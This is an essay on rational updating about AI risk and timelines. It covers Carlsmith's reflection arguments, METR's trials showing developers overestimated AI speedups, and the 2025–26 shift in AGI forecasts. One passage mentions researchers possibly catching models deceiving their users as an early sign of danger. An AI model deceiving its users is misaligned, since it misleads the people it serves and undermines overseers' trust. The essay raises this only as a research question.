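3. If GPT-6 is scary smart, you now think the ticket is worth $50, so you buy it back for $50.

If GPT-6 is a disappointment, you lose $24 on the side bet. If it is scary smart, you lose $30 on the ticket and win $6 on the side bet, so you lose $24 either way. On a $100 ticket, that loss matches the 24-point gap between 18% and 42%.

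Carlsmith had made a mistake of this kind himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. If doom requires such AI, the two numbers imply a risk of 5/65, or about 8%, once it exists. He realised fairly soon that he expected to be much more frightened than that when facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

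Anyone who has published two such numbers can do the same division. It requires no new evidence about AI, so Carlsmith could find the problem without waiting for a better model.

### How far a credence can rise

The rule also limits how confident you can be that your worry will grow by a given factor. Suppose your credence is p and you give probability q to it rising to x times p. Because credence can't fall below zero, your expected later credence is at least q × x × p. That can't be more than p, so q can't be more than 1/x. You should never think it more than 50% likely that a credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

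For very small credences this is a severe limit. Carlsmith's example is David Thorstad, a sceptic who had put the chance of doom at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that credence can give at most a 1 in 50,000 chance to ever reaching 1%. If GPT-6 comes out and they feel slightly worried, so that 1% no longer seems crazy, that reaction is inconsistent with their earlier estimate unless they had thought a model that good was almost impossible. Thorstad later called the figure too generous and doubted that estimating AI risk makes sense at all, which Carlsmith suspects is the deeper disagreement.

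A related limit is easier to use when a new model appears. If you gave a result probability q beforehand, seeing it can multiply your credence in anything else by at most 1/q. Someone who was 90% sure that the next model would pass a certain exam can raise a 20% credence in another claim to at most about 22% after the model passes. By the same arithmetic, Carlsmith's jump from 5% to more than 10% would have required news that he had considered less than 50% likely.

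For people who are nearly certain of doom, the limit applies to falls in credence. Someone at 99.99% can give at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%, because their credence in survival would have to grow a hundredfold. But no matching limit applies to how likely a small credence is to halve. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that a credence of 10% could have a 60% chance of falling to 5% and a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%, and the average would still be 10%.

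### When growing worry is rational

Someone can think doom is unlikely, keep getting more worried, and still be rational, even though the discussion so far suggests otherwise. The researcher Katja Grace gave Carlsmith an example of this.

You are in a boat heading down a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will learn that from a sign one mile ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your chance of dying is therefore 80% × 10% = 8%.

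There is an 80% chance that you will reach the one-mile point and see no sign, which would raise your credence in dying to 10%. So you can predict that you will probably become more worried about something that probably won't happen. The rule still holds because the 20% chance of seeing the sign, which would reduce your credence to zero, balances the rise. If the waterfall later turns out to be small, your worry will disappear.

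Some views about AI imply predictable changes of mind. A person may think that AGI will probably arrive by 2070, that it carries a small risk of killing everyone, and that nobody will be able to tell in advance whether it will do so. Each year that AI progress doesn't stall is some evidence that AGI is coming, so they should expect to get more worried for a while and then, most likely, to be relieved when AGI arrives and doesn't kill everyone.

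This only works if researchers can't learn beforehand whether advanced AI is dangerous. If they can, say by catching models deceiving their users or by finding reliable ways to oversee them, then someone who expects good news should expect some of it to arrive early. Carlsmith thinks there will be some clues, but he leaves open when they will come.

The waterfall example also justifies only a small increase in worry, from 8% to 10%. On Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, even becoming certain that advanced AI was coming would have raised his estimate only from 5% to about 8%. Someone who misses the sign and jumps to 50% must have learned something else or started with the wrong number.

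### Whether to trust the later self

The arithmetic shows that 18% today and 50% later are inconsistent, but not which is wrong. You could raise today's estimate to 42%, or decide now that your later fear will be exaggerated and plan to discount it. Carlsmith mostly chooses the first, and that choice is the part of his argument most open to doubt.

Philosophers have discussed the same choice for decades. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, under which people should treat their future selves as experts. Van Fraassen (1995) writes that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would disturb his judgment. In one of several more examples that Briggs collects, you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% sure you can fly by flapping your arms. In another, a magician is so eloquent that he will convince you he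 knows how a coin landed, whether he does or not. You can predict both beliefs, but you shouldn't adopt either now.

Briggs concludes that the principle binds only people who are certain they will receive true evidence and respond to it correctly. For anyone else, a Dutch book like the one above reveals self-doubt, which is a milder fault than inconsistency. People who are nearly certain of responding well should come close to following the principle. So it can make sense to defer partly to your later gut. If you give it and your present judgment equal weight, you would put doom at 35% given a scary-smart GPT-6, and at 30% overall.

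Carlsmith accepts that people sometimes judge a thing worse up close. Someone with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. Still, he generally trusts his future self more, because he will have much more data by then. He also thinks people can grasp some things only by seeing them up close. He writes that he trusts a soldier to know what a casualty means, even though a journalist may have the right number of casualties.

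This is a good argument about how bad a catastrophe would be, but a weaker one about how likely it is, because a soldier at the front may have no idea how the war is going. The nervous passenger lacks evidence that separates safe flights from dangerous ones, since engines roar and wings shake on both. A person's fear of a new AI model deserves weight to the extent that they have seen something they would be less likely to see if AI were going to turn out well.

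An impressive demonstration may not meet that test. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found, in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A demonstration that everyone expected is weak evidence, even if it is vivid, so this finding is a reason to distrust the jump to 50%. But it also suggests that people would react too little to an informative result. Carlsmith could fairly add that people learn more from using a model than from hearing that it passed a test, and some of the details may surprise them.

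Familiarity can distort the later view in the opposite direction. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes barely react to things they had expected to find frightening. A machine passes a two-hour coding interview in four minutes, but he is still in the same apartment with the same sore back, so it feels as if this can't be what he was scared of. He insists on treating calm and fear alike, so if his future self looks at AGI and isn't scared, he will count that as evidence that he is too worried now. This is consistent, but habituation could mislead him, because a person can become calm by learning that something is safe or just by getting used to it.

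Carlsmith's examples don't settle whether to trust his views from before or after a change of mind. When the paper about the simulated town made him more inclined to believe in simulations, he concluded that his gut had been too slow to adjust. But it may equally have overreacted to the paper. Other people's reactions are not much of a check either if they have all just tried the same model.

### Worry that goes up and down

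Trusting a later self is also difficult because a person's later selves disagree with each other. Carlsmith says his concern varies from day to day. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for doom seems to require an oddly specific chain of events. He says even large swings are compatible with the rule, as long as the averages work out. He also mentions Grace's suggestion that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part they are thinking about.

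A reader objected that this is too generous to people who swing back and forth between the same two numbers. Suppose someone goes from 20% to 30% and back repeatedly. By the 1/x limit, the chance of rising from 20% to 30% is at most 20/30, or two-thirds. Falling back to 20% means that credence in the opposite claim rises from 70% to 80%, and the chance of that is at most 70/80, or seven-eighths. The chance of one round trip is then at most 7/12, and the chance of ten in a row is at most about 0.5%. Anyone who expects to switch between two feelings several times a month for the next year is therefore not responding to evidence.

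Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the same idea into a test. They measure a person's uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when the person is sure. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who starts at 20% has an uncertainty of 0.16, so their total movement should average 0.16 by the time they know the answer. Ten round trips between 20% and 30% add up to 0.20 and leave the person as uncertain as at the start.

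Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found about 20% more movement in their forecasts than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who changed their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a lasting habit.

The objection is right about steady oscillation, and Grace's suggestion explains how it happens but doesn't justify it. If each mood reflects half of the evidence, the best estimate is closer to an average of the moods than to the current one. Similarly, it would be sensible for someone who has just encountered a new model to treat their reaction in the first week as one of several, and to see how they react a month later.

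### Writing the change down beforehand

Carlsmith warns against using this rule to defend an old number. Someone who said 0.00002% and now believes 20% may simply have been wrong before, and it would be silly to stay low for consistency, even though the rule implies that such a large move was almost impossible. People also don't have a complete set of expectations about their future beliefs. Asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato, someone might say one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰, without receiving astonishing evidence in between. The rule is more useful for checking a number before the evidence arrives than for resisting a change afterwards.

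The practical lesson for capability forecasts is to write down, before seeing a result, what it would make you believe. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI, on some stated definition, a 30% chance of arriving by 2035. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that within a year a model will reliably complete software projects that take a skilled engineer a month. She writes that she will go to 40% if this happens and to 15% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, since 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15% = 30%. If the weighted average had been 45%, she would have known that at least one of her numbers was wrong.

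Now suppose the model appears, she spends a weekend with it, and she feels that AGI by 2035 is 70% likely. The model's appearance alone can't justify 70%, because seeing something she considered 60% likely can raise a 30% estimate to at most 50%. She needs another reason, perhaps that the model also did things she hadn't expected, or that she now thinks her original 30% was careless. If she can't find one, she is probably reacting to how impressive the weekend was. Without the written numbers, she might misremember her original estimate as 50%.

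Writing down two numbers also shows how informative a result will be. If she had written 32% and 27%, she would know in advance that the new model shouldn't change her mind much, no matter how it felt to use.

The forecast needs to be a probability for a fixed date. The rule doesn't apply to a median year, so a forecaster can keep saying "twenty years" without breaking it. Augenblick and Rabin also show that when people report only the expected value of some quantity, no pattern of changes proves them irrational, because a small chance of an extreme outcome can justify large swings. The result also has to be specific. "Scary smart" is fine in an essay, but the forecaster could decide afterwards that almost any model did or didn't qualify.

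One of Carlsmith's readers objected that the future self contributes nothing to this exercise, because Carlsmith can only use reasons he already has. That is true, so as with the 20% in the GPT-6 example, someone who can't imagine the model vividly may write down too small a change. Carlsmith's answer is to try harder to imagine it, which may help but can also produce the nervous passenger's mistake.

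A record at least makes the mistake visible. A forecaster can write down conditional predictions about many smaller questions, such as how likely a model is to score well on one coding test if it scores well on another. She will soon find out whether her written numbers or her later reactions were more accurate. If her reactions are usually too strong, she has a reason to discount the next one.

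## The METR trial in which developers misjudged their own speed

In 2025 METR made much the same comparison with software developers. The developers wrote down how much they expected AI to help with each task, did the work, and later estimated how much it had helped. METR could then check both estimates against the time the work had taken.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks. The developers contributed to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, so the results apply to tools that programmers have since replaced.

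### How METR measured the effect

Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the toss, they couldn't make themselves look more productive by splitting one task into three.

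The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When METR allowed AI, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR trained them to use Cursor and paid them $150 an hour. The developers recorded how long each task took, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

The outcome was the percentage change in time:

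S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder. The developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. METR corrected for this with a regression,

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if METR allowed it and 0 if not. The effect is then e^β − 1. A simple comparison of averages gives a 34% increase in time, and the regression gives 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

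METR also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. The table applies each estimate to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 76 minutes |
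| Developers, after the trial | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes (102 to 139) |

The developers were less wrong than the outside experts, but on average every group expected AI to save time. After hours of using the tools, the developers changed their estimate by only four percentage points, which left it 39 points from the measured result. Three-quarters of the developers took longer when they could use AI.

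### How they could miss a slowdown

The developers timed every task themselves, so in principle each of them could have noticed their mistake. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and had to imagine how it would have gone the other way.

Comparing their own averages wouldn't have helped the developers much either. Each developer did about 15 tasks, and some were far longer than others. If one developer's tasks varied as much as the whole set, the average of eight tasks with AI would typically differ from the average of eight without by about 36 minutes, just from chance differences in difficulty. The slowdown was only about 21 minutes on a typical task. METR detected it by combining all the developers' tasks and adjusting for difficulty.

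This explains why the developers missed the slowdown, but not why they believed in a speed-up. Random variation alone would have led some of them to think working with AI was slower. They may have believed in a speed-up because the work felt easier. One developer told METR that using AI "felt like less effort", and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems. But a third noticed no difference, and METR lists this explanation among those with unclear support.

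A simpler experiment makes the METR result more plausible. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people expected short, easy tasks to take 43 seconds with AI, but the tasks took 86. Their predictions for working alone were accurate, at 99 seconds against an actual 94. They therefore expected AI to save 56 seconds, and it saved about 8. Experience made their judgment worse, since those who had used AI in an earlier stage of the experiment were more prone to the error than those who had worked alone.

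*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) suggests that people confuse saving effort with saving time. Another possible explanation it discusses is that people can't picture an AI-assisted task vividly enough to judge how long it will take. Either could apply to professional programmers, though their tasks took about two hours, compared with a minute and a half in this study.

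People may also overlook time spent waiting, but this would explain only a small part of the developers' error. One developer said he went on Twitter while the AI wrote code. Screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent only about 4% of their time waiting for it and another 9% checking and cleaning up its output. On a task that took 119 minutes, that is about 5 minutes of waiting and 11 of checking and cleanup. Even forgetting all 16 minutes would explain less than half of the 39-minute gap between the time they remembered and the time they took.

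Failed attempts also took time. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and solving it himself. If developers remember successful attempts more clearly than failed ones, they will overestimate how much AI helped, but METR didn't test this.

Excessive optimism about AI may have helped cause the slowdown. The developers could ignore AI whenever it didn't help, so if they had cared only about speed and judged it well, they should have been at least as fast with AI allowed as without it. METR considers this optimism one of five likely causes, along with the AI's unreliability, the size of the projects, the developers' familiarity with them, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. Some developers may have knowingly given up speed for comfort, since 69% continued using Cursor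 after the trial, but that wouldn't explain why they thought AI made them faster.

### How far the result applies

The trial's most important limit is that its developers knew their projects unusually well. AI slowed them more on tasks of a kind they had done often. It could help a great deal with unfamiliar work, and one developer who was new to a feature of the version-control system Git thought AI had saved him three hours. An earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite found that AI made programmers 56% faster at building a basic web server from scratch. Both results can be true, because writing a simple new program requires none of the background knowledge a maintainer builds up over five years.

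The sample was also small, and the confidence interval only just excludes zero. A method that allowed for chance in the choice of developers as well as tasks gave a somewhat wider interval. The direction of the effect is therefore less certain than the headline result suggests. The developers' error is much better established, because even if AI had increased the time by only 2%, their estimate of a 20% saving would have been 22 points too optimistic.

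Lack of practice could explain the slowdown, but the trial had too few developers with long experience of Cursor to tell. Although 93% of the developers had used AI models before, only 44% had used Cursor, and those who had were slowed about as much as the rest. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might eventually help. After publication, however, a second developer said he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including him reduces the apparent gain to about zero.

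METR didn't claim that AI slowed most programmers or that it would keep slowing the ones in the trial. In early experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a solution for some of the same projects, though it left out documentation and tests. METR took this as a sign that a real speed-up might come soon.

Experiments in ordinary workplaces have also had mixed results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of coding tools at Microsoft, reviews trials that randomly gave developers access to AI. Some found no significant effect on the number of code changes that projects accepted, and another found a significant increase. Developers can raise that number by dividing their work into smaller pieces, a problem METR avoided by defining the tasks in advance.

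### Why the follow-up was harder to interpret

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and published the results in February (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using coding agents, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
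| All 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates changed sign, but both new intervals include zero. METR thought AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, partly because of what participants told it, but considered the new data very weak evidence of how much.

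The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

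Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI would save him 20% of his total time, but if he submits only the six, the experiment will find no saving.

The tasks that developers withheld from the follow-up because they expected AI to help were probably ones where it would have helped more than average. This supports METR's view that its new estimates are too pessimistic. The developers' expectations in the first trial were wrong, but mainly about AI's overall effect. AI did not slow them on tasks where they had forecast a time saving of at least a third, and it slowed them most on tasks where they had forecast the smallest saving.

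Agents also made it harder to record the time spent on each task, because some developers worked on another task while an agent was running. An hour spent supervising three agents doesn't clearly belong to any one task.

### Faster tasks and more valuable work

Since the experiments had become unreliable, researchers looked for other evidence. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

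People can be right about how much faster AI makes them even when the value of their work rises much less. Suppose a researcher used to do 40 hours of useful work a week. With AI, she finishes the same work in 30 hours and spends the other 10 building data displays that would have taken 80 hours by hand. In 40 hours she has done what would have taken 120 without AI, so she is three times as fast. But if the displays are only as useful as 10 hours of her work without AI, the value of her week's work has risen by 25%.

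The survey answers may also be too high. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold gains or more. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Looking back, the respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were taking longer with AI. This is a reason to distrust the respondents' memory, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because the two groups were different people doing different work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

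METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the first trial and may have corrected for the error it revealed. They may instead have corrected too much, or had work that suited AI less. METR weakly favours the first explanation.

Records of people's work with AI avoid some problems of memory, but someone must still guess how long the work would have taken without it. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January to estimate that work done with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long by hand. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the staff's productivity gain, because people choose to use an agent where it helps most and might not otherwise have done some of the tasks.

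The amount of code written is also hard to use as a measure of productivity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used economic models to estimate that this had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though he notes that colleagues disagree. He assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as before. In the 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of their tasks, yet took longer to finish them. That increase could have been due to chance, but it illustrates how his assumption could be wrong, because developers may write more code without getting more done.

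### The correction to AI 2027

The first trial led one group of forecasters to revise a number their predictions depended on. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. AI 2027 assumed that AI was already speeding up software research at AI companies, and that this effect would grow until research ran at 1.9 times its normal pace by the end of 2026.

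In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with actual events and found that the boost was behind schedule, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate for early 2025. The group told a reader that it had originally set that estimate too high because METR's trial had not come out when it published AI 2027. Its revised estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year.

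The project still thought AI had become considerably more helpful during 2025. It mostly corrected its estimate of the starting level, not the rate of improvement. But overestimating the starting level can make every date in a scenario too early. If the boost takes until December to reach the level assumed for the previous spring and then grows as expected, each later stage arrives most of a year late.

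The trial alone doesn't show how large the correction should be, because its sixteen maintainers of mature open-source projects poorly represent engineers at an AI company, who write more new code and have more experience with AI. The AI Futures Project also considered a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed, but the trial had shown that such self-reports can be badly wrong. Even if the survey is accurate, research as a whole speeds up by less than coding does, because it is still limited by the computing power available for experiments.

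### What developers could judge from use

The developers in the first trial were wrong about AI's average effect, but they judged other aspects of their work fairly well. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. They also had a fair idea of which tasks AI would help with most.

A developer can often check within minutes whether AI has found the right function or written a test that works. For example, one participant didn't know how to write a certain kind of test, and Cursor produced a solution on his third request. His report is good evidence that the tool could do that task. If he had said that AI made him 20% faster, that would have been weaker evidence, because he couldn't observe how long the same week's work would have taken without it.

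The experience of the developer who kept his twenty-hour jobs out of METR's second experiment gives forecasters useful evidence about what coding agents could do by late 2025. He had apparently seen them finish work they could not have done a year earlier. His experience is much weaker evidence of how quickly his project was improving, because that also depends on which jobs he chose, how long he spent checking the results, and whether the extra code was worth having.

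## The change of opinion after coding agents improved, October 2025 to April 2026

Late in 2025, many programmers found that coding agents could finish work they had not trusted them with before. By April 2026, forecasters who had moved their predicted dates for AGI later during much of the previous year were moving them earlier again.

The earlier swing began with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In early 2025 the heads of several AI companies said that AGI, or something like it, was a few years away. The excitement then faded, and over the year the community's forecast for the arrival of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

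Wiblin explained this change in a piece published by 80,000 Hours, which produces his podcast. AI companies had improved their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. This works best in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Contrary to people's hopes, the skill mostly didn't carry over to messier tasks, such as booking a flight or organising an event. More than two-thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from giving models longer to think. That costs money on every question, and there weren't enough chips in the world to repeat the increase. Many people therefore expected slower progress in 2026.

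Wiblin recorded this explanation on 29 January 2026, when opinion was already turning. In February he added an update saying timelines were suddenly very short again. He later said the explanation might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

### What Karpathy said in October

The best-known change of mind was Andrej Karpathy's. He co-founded OpenAI and had led Tesla's work on self-driving cars for five years. On 17 October 2025, in the podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the host Dwarkesh Patel that it would take about ten years to make AI agents work. He had in mind something like an employee or an intern, and said agents could not yet do that job because they forgot what people told them, could not use a computer well and were not intelligent enough.

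Patel asked why it would take ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy replied that his estimate came partly from intuition, after about 15 years of watching other people's predictions about AI turn out right or wrong. He said the problems seemed difficult but solvable, and "it just feels like a decade to me".

He had a more specific reason from his time at Tesla. He described progress there as a "march of nines", in which going from 99% reliability to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. An impressive demonstration may therefore complete only the first of several equally long stages.

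He had also just finished nanochat, a simple copy of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code, and had found agents "not net useful" for writing it. He had written his own routine for keeping eight chips in step during training, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He said they were good at common kinds of code but bad at code nobody had written before. Since AI research needs a lot of new code, this was one reason his timeline was longer than other people's. Fortune (2025) reported that he called his timeline five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions.

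### What he changed his mind about

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. In a post on 26 December, Karpathy compared the new agents to an alien tool that had come without a manual. *Andrej Karpathy on the Evolving Programmer Landscape* (2026) reports that the post had 16 million views. A month later, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he said he had written about 80% of his code by hand in November and left 20% to agents, while in December agents wrote about 80%.

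Karpathy's complaints about agents had changed less than his use of them. In October he said they bloated his code and misunderstood it. In January he said they made wrong assumptions, failed to ask questions, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He still thought anyone with important code should watch them closely. METR's trial is a reason to be careful with programmers' reports of how much AI helps, but Karpathy mainly claimed that he could take on projects that had not been worth the effort before, not that he was faster.

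Wiblin and others called this a complete reversal. Karpathy had certainly reversed his opinion of coding agents, but The Decoder mentions no new date for AGI. The day after the interview, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) had pointed out that Karpathy defined an agent differently than Willison did. Karpathy's definition of AGI was also demanding, since it covered any economically valuable task, including physical work. He could let an agent write most of his code and still think AGI was ten years away.

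His example from February didn't test his reason for expecting a long wait either. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, an agent had built him a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. A dashboard is probably less like nanochat than like the common kinds of code he already thought agents wrote well.

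In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic to use Claude to speed up research on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (2026) interprets this work as preparing Claude to improve itself. In October 2025 he had told Patel that he could help at such a company but doubted he would make a unique difference. His new job suggests that he had become more optimistic about AI doing research, though he may have had other reasons for taking it. The job also gave him an interest in Anthropic's success, which could influence his later statements.

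### How steady progress can feel sudden

The Epoch Capabilities Index did not swing the way opinion did. According to Wiblin, it began rising two to three times faster in September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and has continued at about that rate. GPT-5 was on the trend line, although much of the public considered it a flop in 2025.

Wiblin attributes the sudden change to models becoming less likely to make a mistake at each step of a long task. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time.

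Suppose a programmer could do such a task herself in ten hours. Explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes her five hours, and if the agent fails, she still has to do the whole task. If the agent succeeds with probability P, she spends an average of 5 + 10 × (1 − P) hours.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Her average time if she delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 13.7 hours |
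| 99% | 37% | 11.3 hours |
| 99.5% | 61% | 8.9 hours |
| 99.9% | 90% | 6.0 hours |

Delegating saves her time only if the agent succeeds on more than half of its attempts, which requires about 99.3% reliability per step. If reliability rises from 99% to 99.5%, she should switch from doing every such task herself to delegating them all.

Halving the error rate also roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate. If errors halved every four months, the length of the tasks it could complete would double every four months, as METR's time horizon has recently done. The success rate of the programmer's agent would then rise from 13% to 61% in eight months. If she tried it at the start and gave up on it, she might be astonished when she tried it again eight months later, even though the rate of improvement had not changed.

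Karpathy's march of nines has the same implication if we apply it to single steps. Improving the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% would raise the chance of finishing 100 steps from 0.003% to 37%, which is still not enough for this programmer. Improving it again to 99.9%, which takes no more work than the previous improvement, would raise the chance to 90%. His reason for expecting slow progress is therefore also a reason to expect sudden changes in usefulness.

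The calculation is only an illustration, because real agents can run tests and correct some of their mistakes, and METR's rule of thumb is that they always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others of the same length. The point at which delegation becomes worthwhile also varies from person to person, so we might expect opinion to change more gradually than it did. So many people changed their minds together partly because they tried the agents at about the same time. Claude Code went viral over the winter holidays, according to 80,000 Hours.

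Programmers noticed the same pattern. Willison (2026) wrote in January that small improvements had carried the models "across an invisible capability line", so that they could now solve many harder coding problems.

The index makes it unlikely that AI's general ability jumped suddenly that winter. But it can't rule out a jump in coding, because it covers many other fields as well. Coding may well have improved faster than everything else, since AI companies had made coding agents their top priority.

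### How named forecasters moved

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares published forecasts of when AI will be able to do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The forecasts come from 13 people, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself, a company that sells AI forecasting tools.

Between 2023 and early 2025, most of these forecasters moved their forecasts to earlier dates. During 2025, several moved theirs to later dates, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd, who had written a case for AGI by 2030, moved his to an earlier date that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their forecast moved it to an earlier date.

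FutureSearch included only forecasters who had published at least two precise forecasts with uncertainty ranges, which most famous people in AI have not done. It considers this group's track records the best, but admits that the shared definition fits some of them only loosely.

The agreement in early 2026 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people who reconsidered their forecasts and kept them may not have published anything. FutureSearch rounded the date when each forecast was made to one of four points in time, so some forecasts it labels "late 2025" are from January 2026. Opinion was changing during those weeks, so the rounding could make the change look more sudden than it was.

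FutureSearch's writer says that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update, but admits to feeling able to predict it. As Carlsmith's election example showed, this is a mistake only if the writer also expects to end up, on average, with a probability different from the current one.

### Evidence, imitation or overreaction

Forecasters may have changed their opinions together because they had all seen the same new evidence, some of which did not depend on anyone's mood. In early 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. Wiblin reports that the price of renting an H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December and July, even though the world's available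 computing power was tripling every year. The price probably rose because customers had found the models more useful, although excitement can also drive up prices for a while.

New evidence could also justify earlier dates without any change in the trend, because steady progress is evidence against a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster thought in October that AI progress had a 50% chance of slowing in 2026, and that agents as good as December's were three times as likely to appear if no slowdown was coming. Once they appeared, she should have lowered the chance of a slowdown to 25% and moved her AGI date earlier.

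Imitation probably also contributed. *November Inflection* (2026), by a programmer with almost four decades of experience, describes giving up writing code by hand in late 2025 and quotes Willison's phrase about the invisible line. The programmer's experience was separate from Willison's, but the way of describing it was borrowed from him. Forecasters also follow each other closely, and FutureSearch made its comparison to see whether other people had changed their views in the same way as Kokotajlo and Lifland. Todd's change of view in 2025 is some evidence against imitation, since a forecaster who was just copying the others would have changed later.

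People may also have overreacted to the newest models. 80,000 Hours thinks opinion probably swung too far both times, first towards calm and then towards urgency. The second overreaction was probably worst among people who generalised from coding to all mental work, because most of that winter's surprising results were in coding. Those results were much weaker evidence about whether agents could do other work, such as managing a shop.

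Shared evidence seems to best explain the direction in which forecasters changed their opinions. How much they changed them is harder to explain without a record of what each forecaster had planned to conclude if good coding agents arrived by December.

### Wiblin's audit of the evidence

In July 2026 Wiblin went through the year's evidence one item at a time and noted how each had affected his own forecast.

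| Evidence | Effect on his AGI date | A reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Useful agents arrived about a year before he expected | Earlier | They work best on well-specified tasks |
| AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected | Earlier | The growth rates cover only a few months |
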